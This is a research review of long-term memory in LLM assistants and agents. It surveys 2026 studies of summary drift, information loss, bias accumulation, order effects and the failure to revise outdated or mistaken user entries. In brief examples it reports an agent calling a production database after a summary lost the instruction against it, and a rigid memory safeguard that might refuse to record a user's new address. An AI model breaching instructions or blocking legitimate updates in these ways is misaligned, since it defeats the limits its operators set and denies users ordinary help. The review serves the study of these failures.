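Repeated rewriting loses further information. In an experiment in *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026), a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts from it. When the model kept overwriting its notes with a new summary, it recalled 33% to 56% of the facts at the end, and it did worst when it rewrote most often. When it could search the original pieces instead, it recalled about 95%.

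Much stronger models also lose information this way. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tests AI agents that hand a task to one another with a 300-character note. A new agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent it replaced, so changing agents did no harm. The notes lost information mainly because each agent wrote a new one from the previous note and its own experience. On the tasks with the largest losses, this repeated compression accounted for 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra. Notes of the same length written from the full record avoided that part of the loss.

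That is close to the difference between an updater and a rebuild, and it supports the loss view. However, the notes were about tasks, and losing a fact about a task is different from holding a mistaken belief about a person. If an updater dropped "novice in statistics" as easily as it dropped everything else, the loss would even correct the mistake.

### One preference over several rewrites

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, illustrate drift with a user's taste in food:

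| Version | Text | Change |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | "I like mild spicy food" | |
| Earlier summary | "likes spicy food" | Loses "mild" |
| Later summary | "loves very spicy food" | Makes the preference stronger |

The assistant then suggests wings made with ghost peppers, which are extremely hot. Neither rewrite changes much by itself. The first drops the word "mild" but is still roughly true. The second infers too much, which an updater would be less likely to do if "mild" were still in the summary. Drift can therefore consist of small losses that make small inventions more likely. Lam and colleagues made up this example to explain the idea, so it is not evidence of how often drift happens.

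They also propose a way to measure drift:

drift = 1 − sim(E(current summary), E(original record))

E turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. This score could miss the change in the example, because "likes mild spicy food" and "loves very spicy food" are about the same subject and E may give them very similar lists.

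If each rewrite adds at most ε to the drift, T rewrites add at most T × ε. Lam and colleagues prove that checking the summary against the original messages every N rewrites reduces this limit to about N × ε, plus any error the check leaves behind. With ε at 0.01, the limit after 100 rewrites is 1 without checks and about 0.1 with a check every ten rewrites. Actual drift could be far below these limits, for instance if one rewrite happened to undo another. Lam and colleagues suggest testing whether drift grows steadily over more than 100 turns, but do not run the test.

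Lam and colleagues' full proposal, the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), also rejects new entries that contradict a protected set of core facts. They warn that this could make memory rigid, so an assistant might refuse to record a user's new address. If "novice" were among the core facts, this safeguard against drift would lock in the mistake. SSGM also lets entries fade the longer the assistant goes without using them, but that would not help with an entry it uses in every chat.

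*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives another well-known illustration, in which an agent handles 50 interactions a day and keeps summarizing its history. On the first day, someone tells it never to call the production database directly. By the third round of compression, that instruction is gone, and the agent calls the database. Du names this "summarization drift" and says it resembles problems reported with deployed assistants, but gives no data. It is also an example of loss, because the instruction disappears without its meaning ever changing.

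Some studies have measured changes in meaning, though mostly in other tasks. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate texts into another language and back, and found that the distortion depended on the language in between. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) is closer to the case of a personal summary, and found that memory software often stores a preference as a general instruction, without its personal context. In the same way, "explain this for a beginner" could become "always explain things simply", which is a large change for a single write.

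A summary can also follow a changing preference correctly. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) tracks a simulated user who stops wanting spicy food and pork and begins to like Cantonese dishes and durian. The model's rewritten summary crossed out the old tastes, added the new ones, and kept her requirements for restaurant ratings and delivery times, even when they were irrelevant to the current request. The summary served her better than a system that searched stored records and often failed to find the ones it needed. This result was measured, but only for one user chosen as an example.

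### When memory leaves out the correction

Memory can also keep what a user said and leave out the reply. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, had language models write conversations in which a user states a misconception and the assistant corrects it. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full conversation or only what a memory system had stored. They counted how often the model abandoned an answer it had got right without any context and chose the one that fitted the user's misconception. For GPT-5.2, the rates were:

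| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

In one case, mem0 stored a busy mother's view that it was fine to delay changing a baby who wasn't upset, but left out the assistant's objections. The model then switched to the wrong answer. With mem0, results were similar whether the assistant had agreed with the user or firmly disagreed (43.7% and 42.1% respectively on moral questions). Zep, which stores more of what the assistant says, did better when the assistant disagreed.

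The entry about the mother accurately described the user, who did hold that opinion. The harm came from using it without the other half of the conversation. The statistician could have a similar problem if her summary recorded that she "asked for p-values explained from scratch" but left out an exchange about the class she was preparing.

One result counts against the hardening view. When the user accepted the correction, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9% with mem0 and from 31.0% to 5.8% with MemOS. So these systems do respond when users change their minds. But the user accepted it within the same conversation, before an old summary could influence how the system processed the correction.

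The content of the summaries seems to have mattered more than their length. When Bensal and colleagues replaced mem0's short extracts with prose summaries of about the same length that covered both sides of the conversation, the rate on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of factual recall. In another experiment, longer summaries were not consistently better than shorter ones. GPT-5.2 wrote each of these summaries once and did not revise it, and Bensal and colleagues expect the method to get worse as conversations accumulate and contradict one another.

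They also tried to stop corrections from being lost by labelling the assistant's words as the user's, so that mem0 would store them. This halved the rate on moral questions to 20.3%, but it introduced a new kind of invention, in which some entries described users as holding conflicting views when they had only heard an objection.

### Bias that grows and spreads

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, studied prejudice about social groups. In a 100-turn simulation, a user asked ordinary exam questions, up to 30% of which were embedded in a biased story, such as a complaint about an older colleague who could not learn new software. Every 20 turns, the researchers had the model make decisions, such as salary predictions, about people who differed only in a characteristic like age, race or religion. They measured bias as the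 standard deviation of the groups' average scores, so two groups averaging 60 and 70 would give a value of 5.

Bias grew over time in several models, most clearly in large open-weight ones. When 30% of questions were biased and mem0 was the memory system, bias rose by 5.65 points in DeepSeek-V3.1 by turn 80, but by only 0.72 in Claude Haiku 3. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Bias also spread from one subject to another. When the user expressed only one kind of prejudice, other kinds of bias increased in 70% of comparisons, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Age prejudice was an exception and often reduced the other biases.

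This supports the view that what enters memory matters most, since one kind of bad input can affect unrelated decisions. A wrong entry about the statistician's skill might similarly change how an assistant judges her job prospects. But new biased messages kept arriving throughout the simulation, so the growth may only reflect their increasing number, and the experiment does not show that an early prejudice would have grown without them. According to the experiment's formal description, the system also adds each exchange to memory rather than rewriting a summary.

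Ma and colleagues tested a remedy in which a second model, without access to the long-term memory, labels biased memories so that the assistant reads them as opinions. In the DeepSeek assistant using mem0, bias rose by 5.65 points without an auditor, 2.55 with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the auditor, and 6.25 with a small Llama model. The abstract describes labelling memories when the system writes them, but the method section and the auditor's prompt describe labelling them after retrieval. If the labels are added after retrieval, the assistant gets a warning but the stored text doesn't change.

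### How new mistakes and old ones add up

Invention and resistance to revision also multiply each other's effects. Suppose an updater adds an average of a mistaken entries at each update, and each one has a probability s of surviving every later update. With no limit on length, the number of mistakes in the summary eventually settles at

a ÷ (1 − s)

If the updater adds one mistake per update and 90% of existing mistakes survive each update, the summary eventually levels off at ten mistakes. If 99% survive, it levels off at 100. Halving the rate of invention would then reduce the total to 50, while lowering survival to 90% would reduce it to ten. Every mistake in this example begins as an invention, but the number in the summary depends mostly on how long each one lasts.

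A high survival rate still does not prove lock-in. None of the experiments on invention, loss and drift tests for lock-in, because none gives an updater the same messages about a stable trait in different orders. They suggest several ways "novice in statistics" could get into the summary, but do not show whether rewriting then helps keep it there.

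## Does the order of the evidence change the summary?

If we run the same updater twice on the statistician's messages, once with her simple requests first and once with her technical questions first, the three views lead to different expectations about the two summaries. They also differ on what happens if the order stays the same but the updater reads the messages one at a time instead of many at once.

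| View | If the order changes | If the updater runs more often |
|---|---|---|
| Early mistakes harden | Early messages win | More errors, because each update builds on the last |
| Keeping earlier conclusions is usually right | Little difference once there is plenty of evidence | Little difference |
| Invention, loss and drift do more harm | Late messages win, if anything, because early details go through more rewrites | More errors, because each rewrite can add or lose something |

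If each rewrite keeps a given detail 90% of the time, a detail from the first of ten updates has a 39% chance of reaching the final summary (0.9⁹). An experiment that changes only how messages are grouped into updates can't distinguish hardening from loss, since either would make frequent updates worse. Changing the order of the messages can, because early messages would have more influence than late ones under hardening and less under loss.

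### One update or many

The largest differences between groupings appear when AI agents write lessons for themselves. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that it had already solved without any memory. In these puzzles, the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions and had it write general lessons, either from all 19 solutions at once or by revising the lessons after each puzzle. The model then tried the same puzzles again with access to the lessons.

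When GPT-5.4 wrote the lessons in one pass, its accuracy stayed at the ceiling or within one puzzle of it. When it revised them puzzle by puzzle, accuracy fell to 52.6%, or 10 of the 19, after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles the model failed. In the body, 54% is the share it still solved, which fits the count of ten much better.)

The gap shrank when Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment ten times. Accuracy averaged 70.0% with one pass and 55.8% with puzzle-by-puzzle updates, so the one-pass lessons no longer kept the model near 100% either. Some of that fall may reflect luck in choosing the 19 puzzles. On a wider set of 33 that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time, it averaged only 58.5% without memory. But that luck can't explain the 14-point difference between the two methods, because both used the same puzzles. On the wider set, ten rounds of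 updating lowered the average to 38.5%, and the model now failed 13 puzzles in all ten runs.

More capable agents also got worse eventually. Zhang and colleagues let four newer models manage their own memory, including inspecting, revising and deleting anything in it, and tested them at intervals on 50 puzzles.

| Model | Without memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
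| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models peaked within the first 128 steps and then lost at least ten points. Some decline is expected because the peak is the best of several scores, and Claude Sonnet 5 still finished ahead of where it started. Even so, the pattern fits the loss view better than the hardening view. If early entries were hard to remove, the good early lessons should have lasted too.

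### What the repeated updates damage

Zhang and colleagues suggest that early lessons anchor later ones, so small mistakes compound. They tested part of this idea by giving GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order while restricting what it could see or do at each update. Without any memory, it scored 38.6% on the test puzzles.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 updates |
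|---|---|
| Rewrite earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| See earlier lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| See earlier lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the original solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Hiding the earlier lessons raised accuracy from 50% to 70%, which is good evidence that old entries can spoil new ones. However, the effect depended on the number of updates. When the model read eight puzzles at a time, and so made fewer updates, hiding the earlier lessons lowered accuracy from 60% to 52% after 100 puzzles and from 58% to 56% after 200. Old entries help a model place new material. Without them it could not avoid duplicates, and in the runs with eight puzzles at a time it accumulated almost five times as many entries. Some of the gain from hiding them may therefore have come from having more text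 to draw on.

The paper describes these results as effects of order as well as grouping, but it mainly compares one update with many. It does not include a run with the puzzles in reverse order, so it cannot show that the earliest lessons have the most influence. Anchoring is still a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it. The lessons are also about solving puzzles, where dropping one condition can make a rule useless, while a description like "novice in statistics" is much simpler to store.

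### Frequent updates can help with people

Two studies of people's interests suggest the opposite. In *StreamProfileBench*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) had models maintain profiles of real users of five Chinese social media platforms and predict which topics each user would post about next. They then varied how many posts the model read per update. On a score that balances recurring interests against new ones, DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 50.0% with the fewest posts per update, 45.7% with the most, and 39.1% when it read all the posts at once with no running profile. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56.1%, 50.2% and 53.7% in the same three conditions.

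These scores depend on knowing what a person cares about now, and small groups may help just by drawing attention to the latest posts. In a separate test, Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without its earlier profile as with it. An updater could score well on this measure and still be wrong about a stable trait, such as the statistician's skill.

Meta's system for describing what Instagram and Facebook users like also does slightly better when it merges new activity into the existing profile than when it rewrites the profile from the full history. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) tested each method on 1,000 users. Merging scored slightly higher on both precision (the share of listed interests that matched a reference profile) and recall (the share of reference interests that were listed). The merged profile consists of separate interests, and the system filters out those with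 too little support in the user's activity, so a bad entry has less chance to spread than in free prose.

Processing evidence in large groups can also lose information. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) tested two memory tools, mem0 and MemU, on conversations of increasing length. Both process a whole session at once, and both missed more of the evidence as sessions grew. Whether they kept a fact depended partly on what else the user had talked about in the same session. Grouping has an effect, but its direction varies across these studies, and none of them reversed the order of the evidence.

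### When a clarification comes late

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces early posterior collapse with an example. A user asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting, then learns that the memo is for engineers examining why a software release failed. It adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board paper.

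Lin and colleagues say early posterior collapse occurs when the assistant behaves as though its first reading were certain before anything has settled the question, and that reading still affects its answers after a later clarification has ruled it out. Both conditions are necessary because an assistant that becomes certain too soon might still drop the reading when corrected. The researchers can't observe the model's probabilities directly, so they have a judge model score each final answer for "contamination", meaning traces of the rejected reading in its wording, content or structure.

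Researchers wrote 290 short writing, planning and coding tasks and varied whether the ambiguous request or the clarification came first. By the end, the model had equivalent information in both cases, but it succeeded less often when the ambiguous request came first.

| Model | Clarification first | Ambiguous request first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.4% | 45.7% |

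This is path dependence in the direction expected under the hardening view. Lin and colleagues warn, though, that the effect could partly reflect recency or the position of text in the prompt. When the clarification comes first, the request probably sits closest to the answer, which alone might help. Contamination also did not rise consistently with the ambiguous order in both models. The study covers only two models, both from 2025 and from the same company, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged all the answers, including its own.

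The kind of task mattered more than the order. When the ambiguous request came first, models succeeded in 69.3% of writing tasks but only 24.4% of coding tasks, and contamination was about twice as high in code. An early assumption can determine a program's structure, which makes the program harder to revise than a paragraph. A summary of a person is more like a paragraph, unless other entries depend on an early mistake.

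### Summaries that erase doubt

Lin and colleagues also replaced the full conversation with a summary. Success rose from 43.2% to 48.7%, but contamination also rose, from 0.177 to 0.228. Contamination was higher still, at 0.295, with a ledger that held a single current description of the task. It was highest, at 1.029, when the model was asked to list several possible readings, apparently because it kept the rejected ones on its list.

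A closer look at the summaries found that 62.5% erased the ambiguity in the original request, but only 5.0% contained the wrong reading. So the updater seems to drop the "perhaps" often, as the second step in the hardening argument describes, but in these tasks this seldom produced a false statement. The statistician's summary could likewise lose its uncertainty without calling her a novice.

The most direct evidence that an old reading does the damage comes from telling the model to abandon it. After the clarification, Lin and colleagues instructed the model to discard its earlier assumptions and start again from the corrected request. This "rollback" raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and cut contamination from 0.100 to zero. They also compared four ways of responding to an ambiguous request:

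| Response | Committed to the wrong reading | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Ask first, then start afresh from the reply | 0% | 0 |

Asking a question prevented the wrong commitment, but only a fresh start removed every trace of the rejected reading. There were only about 200 supplementary trials, including these, and Lin and colleagues present them as checks on the mechanism rather than as a solution. The model in these trials also received an explicit correction, which an updater seldom gets. An updater that has only the old summary and the newest messages also has little material for a fresh start.

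### Reversing the records

In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to the comparison at the start of this section. They gave a memory system the same records of a user's conversations, once in the original order and once in reverse. They kept the text and dates the same and chose questions whose correct answers did not depend on the order. The main test used 63 questions about 29 invented users, each with four to seven records.

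The memory system they studied most closely groups similar records and keeps only the last to arrive in each group. On average, the memories built from the original and reversed orders shared only about 6% of their records. Reversing the order raised accuracy by 44 percentage points because the useful records tended to come early. In the original order, the system discarded them because later records arrived, not because it had misread anything.

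To find the stage responsible, Xu and colleagues let the order affect either the grouping or the choice of which record to keep. The surviving records changed for all 63 questions when the order affected only the choice, and for four when it affected only the grouping. They then calculated how often a record that supported the right answer would survive across all 18,336 possible orders. They did not generate answers for this part.

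| Which record the system keeps from each group | Original order | Reversed | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last to arrive | 11.6% | 63.5% | 31.6% |
| First to arrive | 63.5% | 11.6% | 31.9% |
| Latest in the original list, whenever it arrives | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.8% |

The first two rules treat order in opposite ways, so whether the summary follows early or late evidence depends on which one the programmer chose. The third rule has almost no path dependence, but it is the worst on average because it consistently discards the useful record. A summary that is the same in every order may therefore still be wrong.

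Most of the harm here comes from discarded records. On 33 questions where the system had discarded the only supporting record under one order of the evidence, accuracy was 21% without that record and 88% once the researchers put it back. Adding an unrelated record of the same length instead raised accuracy to only 28%.

The results changed direction on longer histories of 38 to 62 sessions. A system that kept the last eight items it received answered 20.6% of 470 questions correctly in the original order and 8.1% in reverse order. The gap was widest for questions about facts that had changed, where the answer was usually in a recent session.

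Xu and colleagues also tested a system modelled on MemoChat, which is more like an updater because it summarizes conversations by topic. Reversing the order changed the text it supplied for all 63 questions but had little effect on the answers. Answers differed between orders only 5.9 percentage points more often than between repeated runs in the same order, compared with 52.9 points for the system that kept whatever arrived last. In a follow-up with 34 questions, accuracy was 87.6% in one order and 87.4% in the other. This is mildly reassuring about summaries, but the system also passed along parts of the original conversations, so the answers did not depend on the summaries alone.

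### Different orders, similar results

Order effects can also fade as evidence accumulates, consistent with the case for keeping earlier conclusions. *ROZA Graphs* (Penaroza, 2026) describes a question-answering system that records whether the model used or rejected each passage of text, and why. When a passage turns up again, the model sees those earlier verdicts. Penaroza ran the same 387 questions in three orders with Claude Haiku 4.5, and accuracy was 56.6%, 57.4% and 58.7%.

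In a second check, on 1,100 questions with Claude Sonnet 4, the benefit varied more with order. The memory improved accuracy by 3.55, 2.64 and 1.18 points in the three orders. In the order with the smallest gain, some hard questions came early, before the system had gathered enough verdicts to correct a bad verdict. In that order, the memory lowered accuracy by 1.8 points on questions where between a quarter and half of the passages had a history, but it raised accuracy on such questions by 5.8 and 8.4 points in the other two. Where more than half of the passages had a history, the memory helped in every order. Penaroza interprets this as early misdirection that later evidence dilutes.

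Dilution was possible because the system keeps each verdict as a separate record, so twenty good verdicts can outweigh one bad one. If the statistician's summary just says "novice", it contains no count of earlier evidence for her later questions to outnumber. The system also reuses verdicts only from runs that ended in a correct answer, whereas an updater rarely gets feedback on whether its description of someone was right. When Penaroza made that signal less reliable by randomly reversing 10% of the labels for correct and incorrect answers, three attempts gave accuracies from 53.0% to 59.9%, a wider spread than the three orders had produced. Similar accuracy across the orders also doesn't mean that the stored verdicts were the same.

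### Does early evidence win?

Models are often sensitive to order, but they do not consistently favour early evidence. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), language models estimated an unknown function from a series of measurements, and the same measurements in different orders could lead to different final estimates. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method, gave the same final estimate whatever the order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested one piece of evidence at four positions in a list of ten, with neutral text in the other places. In four models, the evidence shifted the stated belief further when it came first. But in an arithmetic test in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), every model gave more weight to later evidence. Whether early or late evidence has more influence seems to depend on the task, as it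 did in the human experiments.

An earlier judgement can influence a later one even when the order of the evidence stays the same. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, asked models to estimate risks for intensive-care patients. With the current evidence fixed, raising the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new one by 26.2 percentage points. Some influence is reasonable, since an earlier assessment may reflect facts that the current evidence leaves out. More worryingly, when seeing the preceding judgement changed a model's estimate, it increased the error more often than it reduced it. This is similar to an updater reading "novice" before a new message, except that a patient's condition can change between assessments.

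There is good evidence that order can change what a memory system keeps and how well a model uses it. The evidence for primacy is much weaker. Lin and colleagues found a pattern that resembles it within single conversations. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, however, the retention rule determined whether the start or the end of the history was favored.

None of these experiments gave an updater the same messages about a stable trait in opposite orders and then compared the descriptions it wrote, which is the crucial test for written descriptions of people. The pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* did not vary the order either, and the paper leaves for future work a version without the instruction to keep old entries.

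## Do mistaken entries survive contrary evidence?

An experiment can test whether evidence against an entry leads the updater to revise it, even without reversing the order of the messages. The statistician could provide such evidence more or less openly. She could write "I am not a novice", or mention the class she is preparing, which removes the reason for the entry. She could say that she reviews papers for a statistics journal, which is hard to square with "novice" but doesn't refer to the entry. Or she could keep asking technical questions. If early mistakes become hard to correct, the entry should be most likely to survive in the last case, because no single message forces the updater to reconsider it.

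### When someone says the entry is wrong

Explicit corrections often work if they reach the memory. The tools Kwon tested updated Alice's access rights when they received the news, and in Bensal and colleagues' experiment, far fewer errors followed when the user accepted the correction. But old entries can remain beside the new one. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a case where mem0 had stored "7 years" as the answer to a question about what a grandmother gave Caroline. After the answer was corrected to "necklace", mem0 retrieved five records. The correction ranked first and the model answered correctly, but the other four records came from the old answer.

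Correcting the stored note seems to work better than correcting the assistant in conversation. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen models in two personal agent programs that write their own notes. In the first chat, a simulated user makes a questionable claim, such as that throwing away belongings is never right. In the second, the agent has no history except its notes, and the user asks three neutral questions. The answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. The note may not explain the whole gap, since a model that accepts a claim is probably more likely both to save it and to repeat it. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user did.

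Mao and colleagues tried four remedies with one model, MiniMax-M3. Editing the note reduced failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one program and from 37.9% to 31.6% in the other. The gains were small, but MiniMax-M3 had saved the claim in less than a quarter of runs, so most runs had no note to edit. Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Sol failed in about 15% and 13% of runs in the two programs, compared with 71% and 53% for GPT-5.5. However, a saved note still more than doubled the newer generation's failure rate.

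When new evidence directly contradicts a summary, an updater may correct only part of it. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out tasks in text-based simulated environments. At each step, a small language model rewrites the agent's notes from the previous notes, the last action and the latest observation, much as an updater does. In one update, the old notes placed the agent in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The new observation placed the agent in the kitchen and described the pot as empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot.

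That claim lasted through further updates, despite repeated observations of an empty pot. It then became ambiguous and disappeared, but the fact that the pot was empty never appeared in the notes. The location in the notes later became wrong again, although the agent was still in the kitchen.

Choi and colleagues chose this run after seeing the results, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often. It also does not prove lock-in, which would require evidence that the model would not have invented the substance if it had seen the empty pot first. The location error came back after a correction, which suggests that this model sometimes wrote false claims even when its previous notes were right.

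### When the reason for an entry goes away

A truth maintenance program drops a conclusion when its last justification fails and keeps it while another remains. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. In its simplest task, a model chooses the candidate who has priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In one example, B has priority and the highest score, 9 against 7 and 5. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should still be B. In other cases the candidate with priority does not have the highest score, so the answer should change.

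Before the withdrawal, the ten open-weight models all chose correctly. Afterwards they did well when the answer should change, but they were right less than half the time when it should stay the same. The researchers also adapted three existing benchmarks, with these average results:

| Task | Before withdrawal | After, if the answer should stay | After, if the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
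| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| Tracking changes over time (bAbI) | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Logical inference (FOLIO) | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| Logical inference (ProofWriter) | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

The pattern reverses on bAbI, and the models were already weak on both logic tests before the withdrawal. Averaged over the four tasks, though, accuracy fell by 30.3 points where the answer should have stayed the same and by only 4.7 where it should have changed. The models often treated the loss of one reason as evidence against the conclusion. They also differed widely, with Llama-3.1-8B keeping the right candidate in 91.1% of cases and Qwen3-14B in 17.1%.

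Having the models write a brief reason before answering raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across the four tasks. Training on similar cases added 31.5 to 53.2 points on the task the models were trained on, but models trained only on choosing candidates gained just 2 to 6 points on the other three.

Deleting an entry that still has support is the opposite of lock-in. Suppose the statistician's summary contains the entry "novice" because she asked for a beginner's explanation and also misread a p-value. Learning about the class removes the first reason but not the second, yet an updater might delete the entry anyway. GPT-5.1 made the opposite mistake in DERELAB, usually keeping conclusions that a new fact had defeated.

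The difference may come from how the models received the new information. Park and colleagues told each model exactly which premise to drop, then repeated the question. In DERELAB, the model had to work out for itself that a new fact was an exception. The statistician's updater has a task more like DERELAB's, because she mentions the class without saying which entry it undermines. Unlike the models in both experiments, the updater may also no longer have the request the entry was based on.

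### When a conflict is only implied

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice unannounced changes in people's lives. Each of its 400 scenarios has an early message that supports a belief about the user and a later one that implies the belief is no longer true. In a Type I conflict, both messages concern the same thing. For example, a user who said they live in Seattle later mentions getting the utilities connected at a new Portland apartment. In a Type II conflict, a change in one part of life affects another, as when someone who cycles to work breaks a leg.

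The researchers placed the two messages in a history of up to 150,000 tokens and tested each scenario with three kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best:

| Kind of question | Example | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the old belief | Does the user still cycle to work? | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old belief for granted | Since the user cycles every day, what maintenance does the bike need? | 30% | 14% |
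| Depends on the belief without mentioning it | What is a good commuting plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

These scores average 55.2%, compared with 31.3% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15.7% for GPT-5.4. Gemini could usually tell that a belief was out of date when asked about it, but usually failed to object when a question assumed the belief was still true. A summary that begins "novice in statistics" might work like such an assumption in every new chat.

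In tests by Chao and colleagues, LightMem often retrieved the new evidence but still answered incorrectly. It was the best of the five existing memory tools they tested, and it was running on the older model GPT-4o-mini. For the first two kinds of question, it retrieved the new message 77.5% of the time. When it did, it still gave wrong answers to 56.1% of questions about the old belief and 99.0% of those that took the belief for granted.

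LightMem missed most conflicts when it stored the new message. It looked up three related entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but flagged only 3.3% of those outdated entries for an update. It therefore caught about 2% of the conflicts (0.605 × 0.033). An updater that rewrites one summary has an advantage because its input always includes the old entry, but LightMem's low update rate suggests that having the entry may not be enough.

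Scores on this benchmark have since risen, at least for memory systems. *The Memory Trust Gap* (September 2026) still cited 55.2% as the best result for a model. CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues that checks old entries as new evidence arrives, reached 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini. *TRACE* (2026) later recorded 81.67% for CUPMEM with a Qwen model on one group of 20 Type II scenarios.

These scores all concern outdated entries, so they are only indirect evidence about lock-in. The user did live in Seattle when they said so, and reversing the two messages would change the right answer. A model may miss the significance of the later message without giving the earlier one extra weight. The ordinary models in the test also read the conversations directly, not a summary of them.

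Some of the conflicts are debatable too. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion, driven indoors by dry heat, in their boot. The benchmark treats this as a sign that the user has moved, but they could be on holiday. The difficulty of connecting a message to an entry it doesn't mention also applies to lock-in. A model that fails to connect an apartment in Portland with "lives in Seattle" may also fail to connect a question about mixed models with "novice".

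### When the conversation moves on

The statistician's technical questions are the least explicit challenge to the entry about her, and researchers have studied this kind of challenge least. The pilot in *The Personalization Mirage* reported how often models removed entries, but not how many entries the new messages had cast doubt on. In the closest experiments, researchers plant an error in a memory and track it as the conversation continues.

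Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted errors in an assistant's replies and traced each one over the next twelve turns. They built 144 conversations around preferences, profiles, plans, routines, decisions and constraints. A wrong reply can affect later answers by two routes, because the memory system may store it and the user's next question may build on it. To separate these routes, the researchers continued each conversation in four versions:

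| What the memory system reads | What the user responds to | What the version measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | Correct reply | The baseline |
| Wrong reply | Correct reply | The effect through memory |
| Correct reply | Wrong reply | The effect through the user's questions |
| Wrong reply | Wrong reply | The total effect |

The error soon faded from ordinary replies. One turn after the mistake, it appeared more often than in the baseline, by 58.4 percentage points for the model Qwen2.5-7B and 64.2 for OLMo3-7B. By the twelfth turn, the gaps had narrowed to 4.0 and 6.7 points, shrinking by about a fifth each turn on average.

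An error can disappear from a model's replies just because the subject has changed. Xiao and colleagues therefore also asked directly about the disputed fact at each turn, inspected the memory, and measured the probability the model assigned to the wrong answer. By these measures, the error lasted longer than it did in the replies. It could disappear from the replies but remain in the memory, or still make the wrong answer more likely.

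Memory was the stronger route by all three measures. Together, the two routes generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and often less. This is limited evidence against the hardening argument's claim that a mistaken entry and the user's replies to simplified answers reinforce each other. Twelve turns is a short time, and once one route has produced an error, the other can add little.

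In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers repaired the damage just before the third turn after the mistake. Without the repair, the mistake raised the rate of wrong answers to direct questions by an average of 17.8 points over the turns that followed.

| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 points | |
| The conversation, so that questions no longer build on the error | 12.9 points | 27.5% |
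| The memory | 5.3 points | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.3 points | 98.3% |

Each repair restored an error-free version of the conversation or the memory, which a real assistant would not have. The result therefore shows where the error caused damage, but not whether an updater could have found it. Both answering models have only seven billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind leading assistants, and another model simulated the user.

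The design of the memory also mattered. In the main experiment, a model rewrote the memory after every turn. When the system instead stored each exchange as a separate entry, the error stayed in memory throughout. An assistant that stores separate entries must also retrieve the right one. *StaleBench* (2026) found that a search over old and new versions of the same fact returned the outdated version 53% of the time, because both matched the question about equally well.

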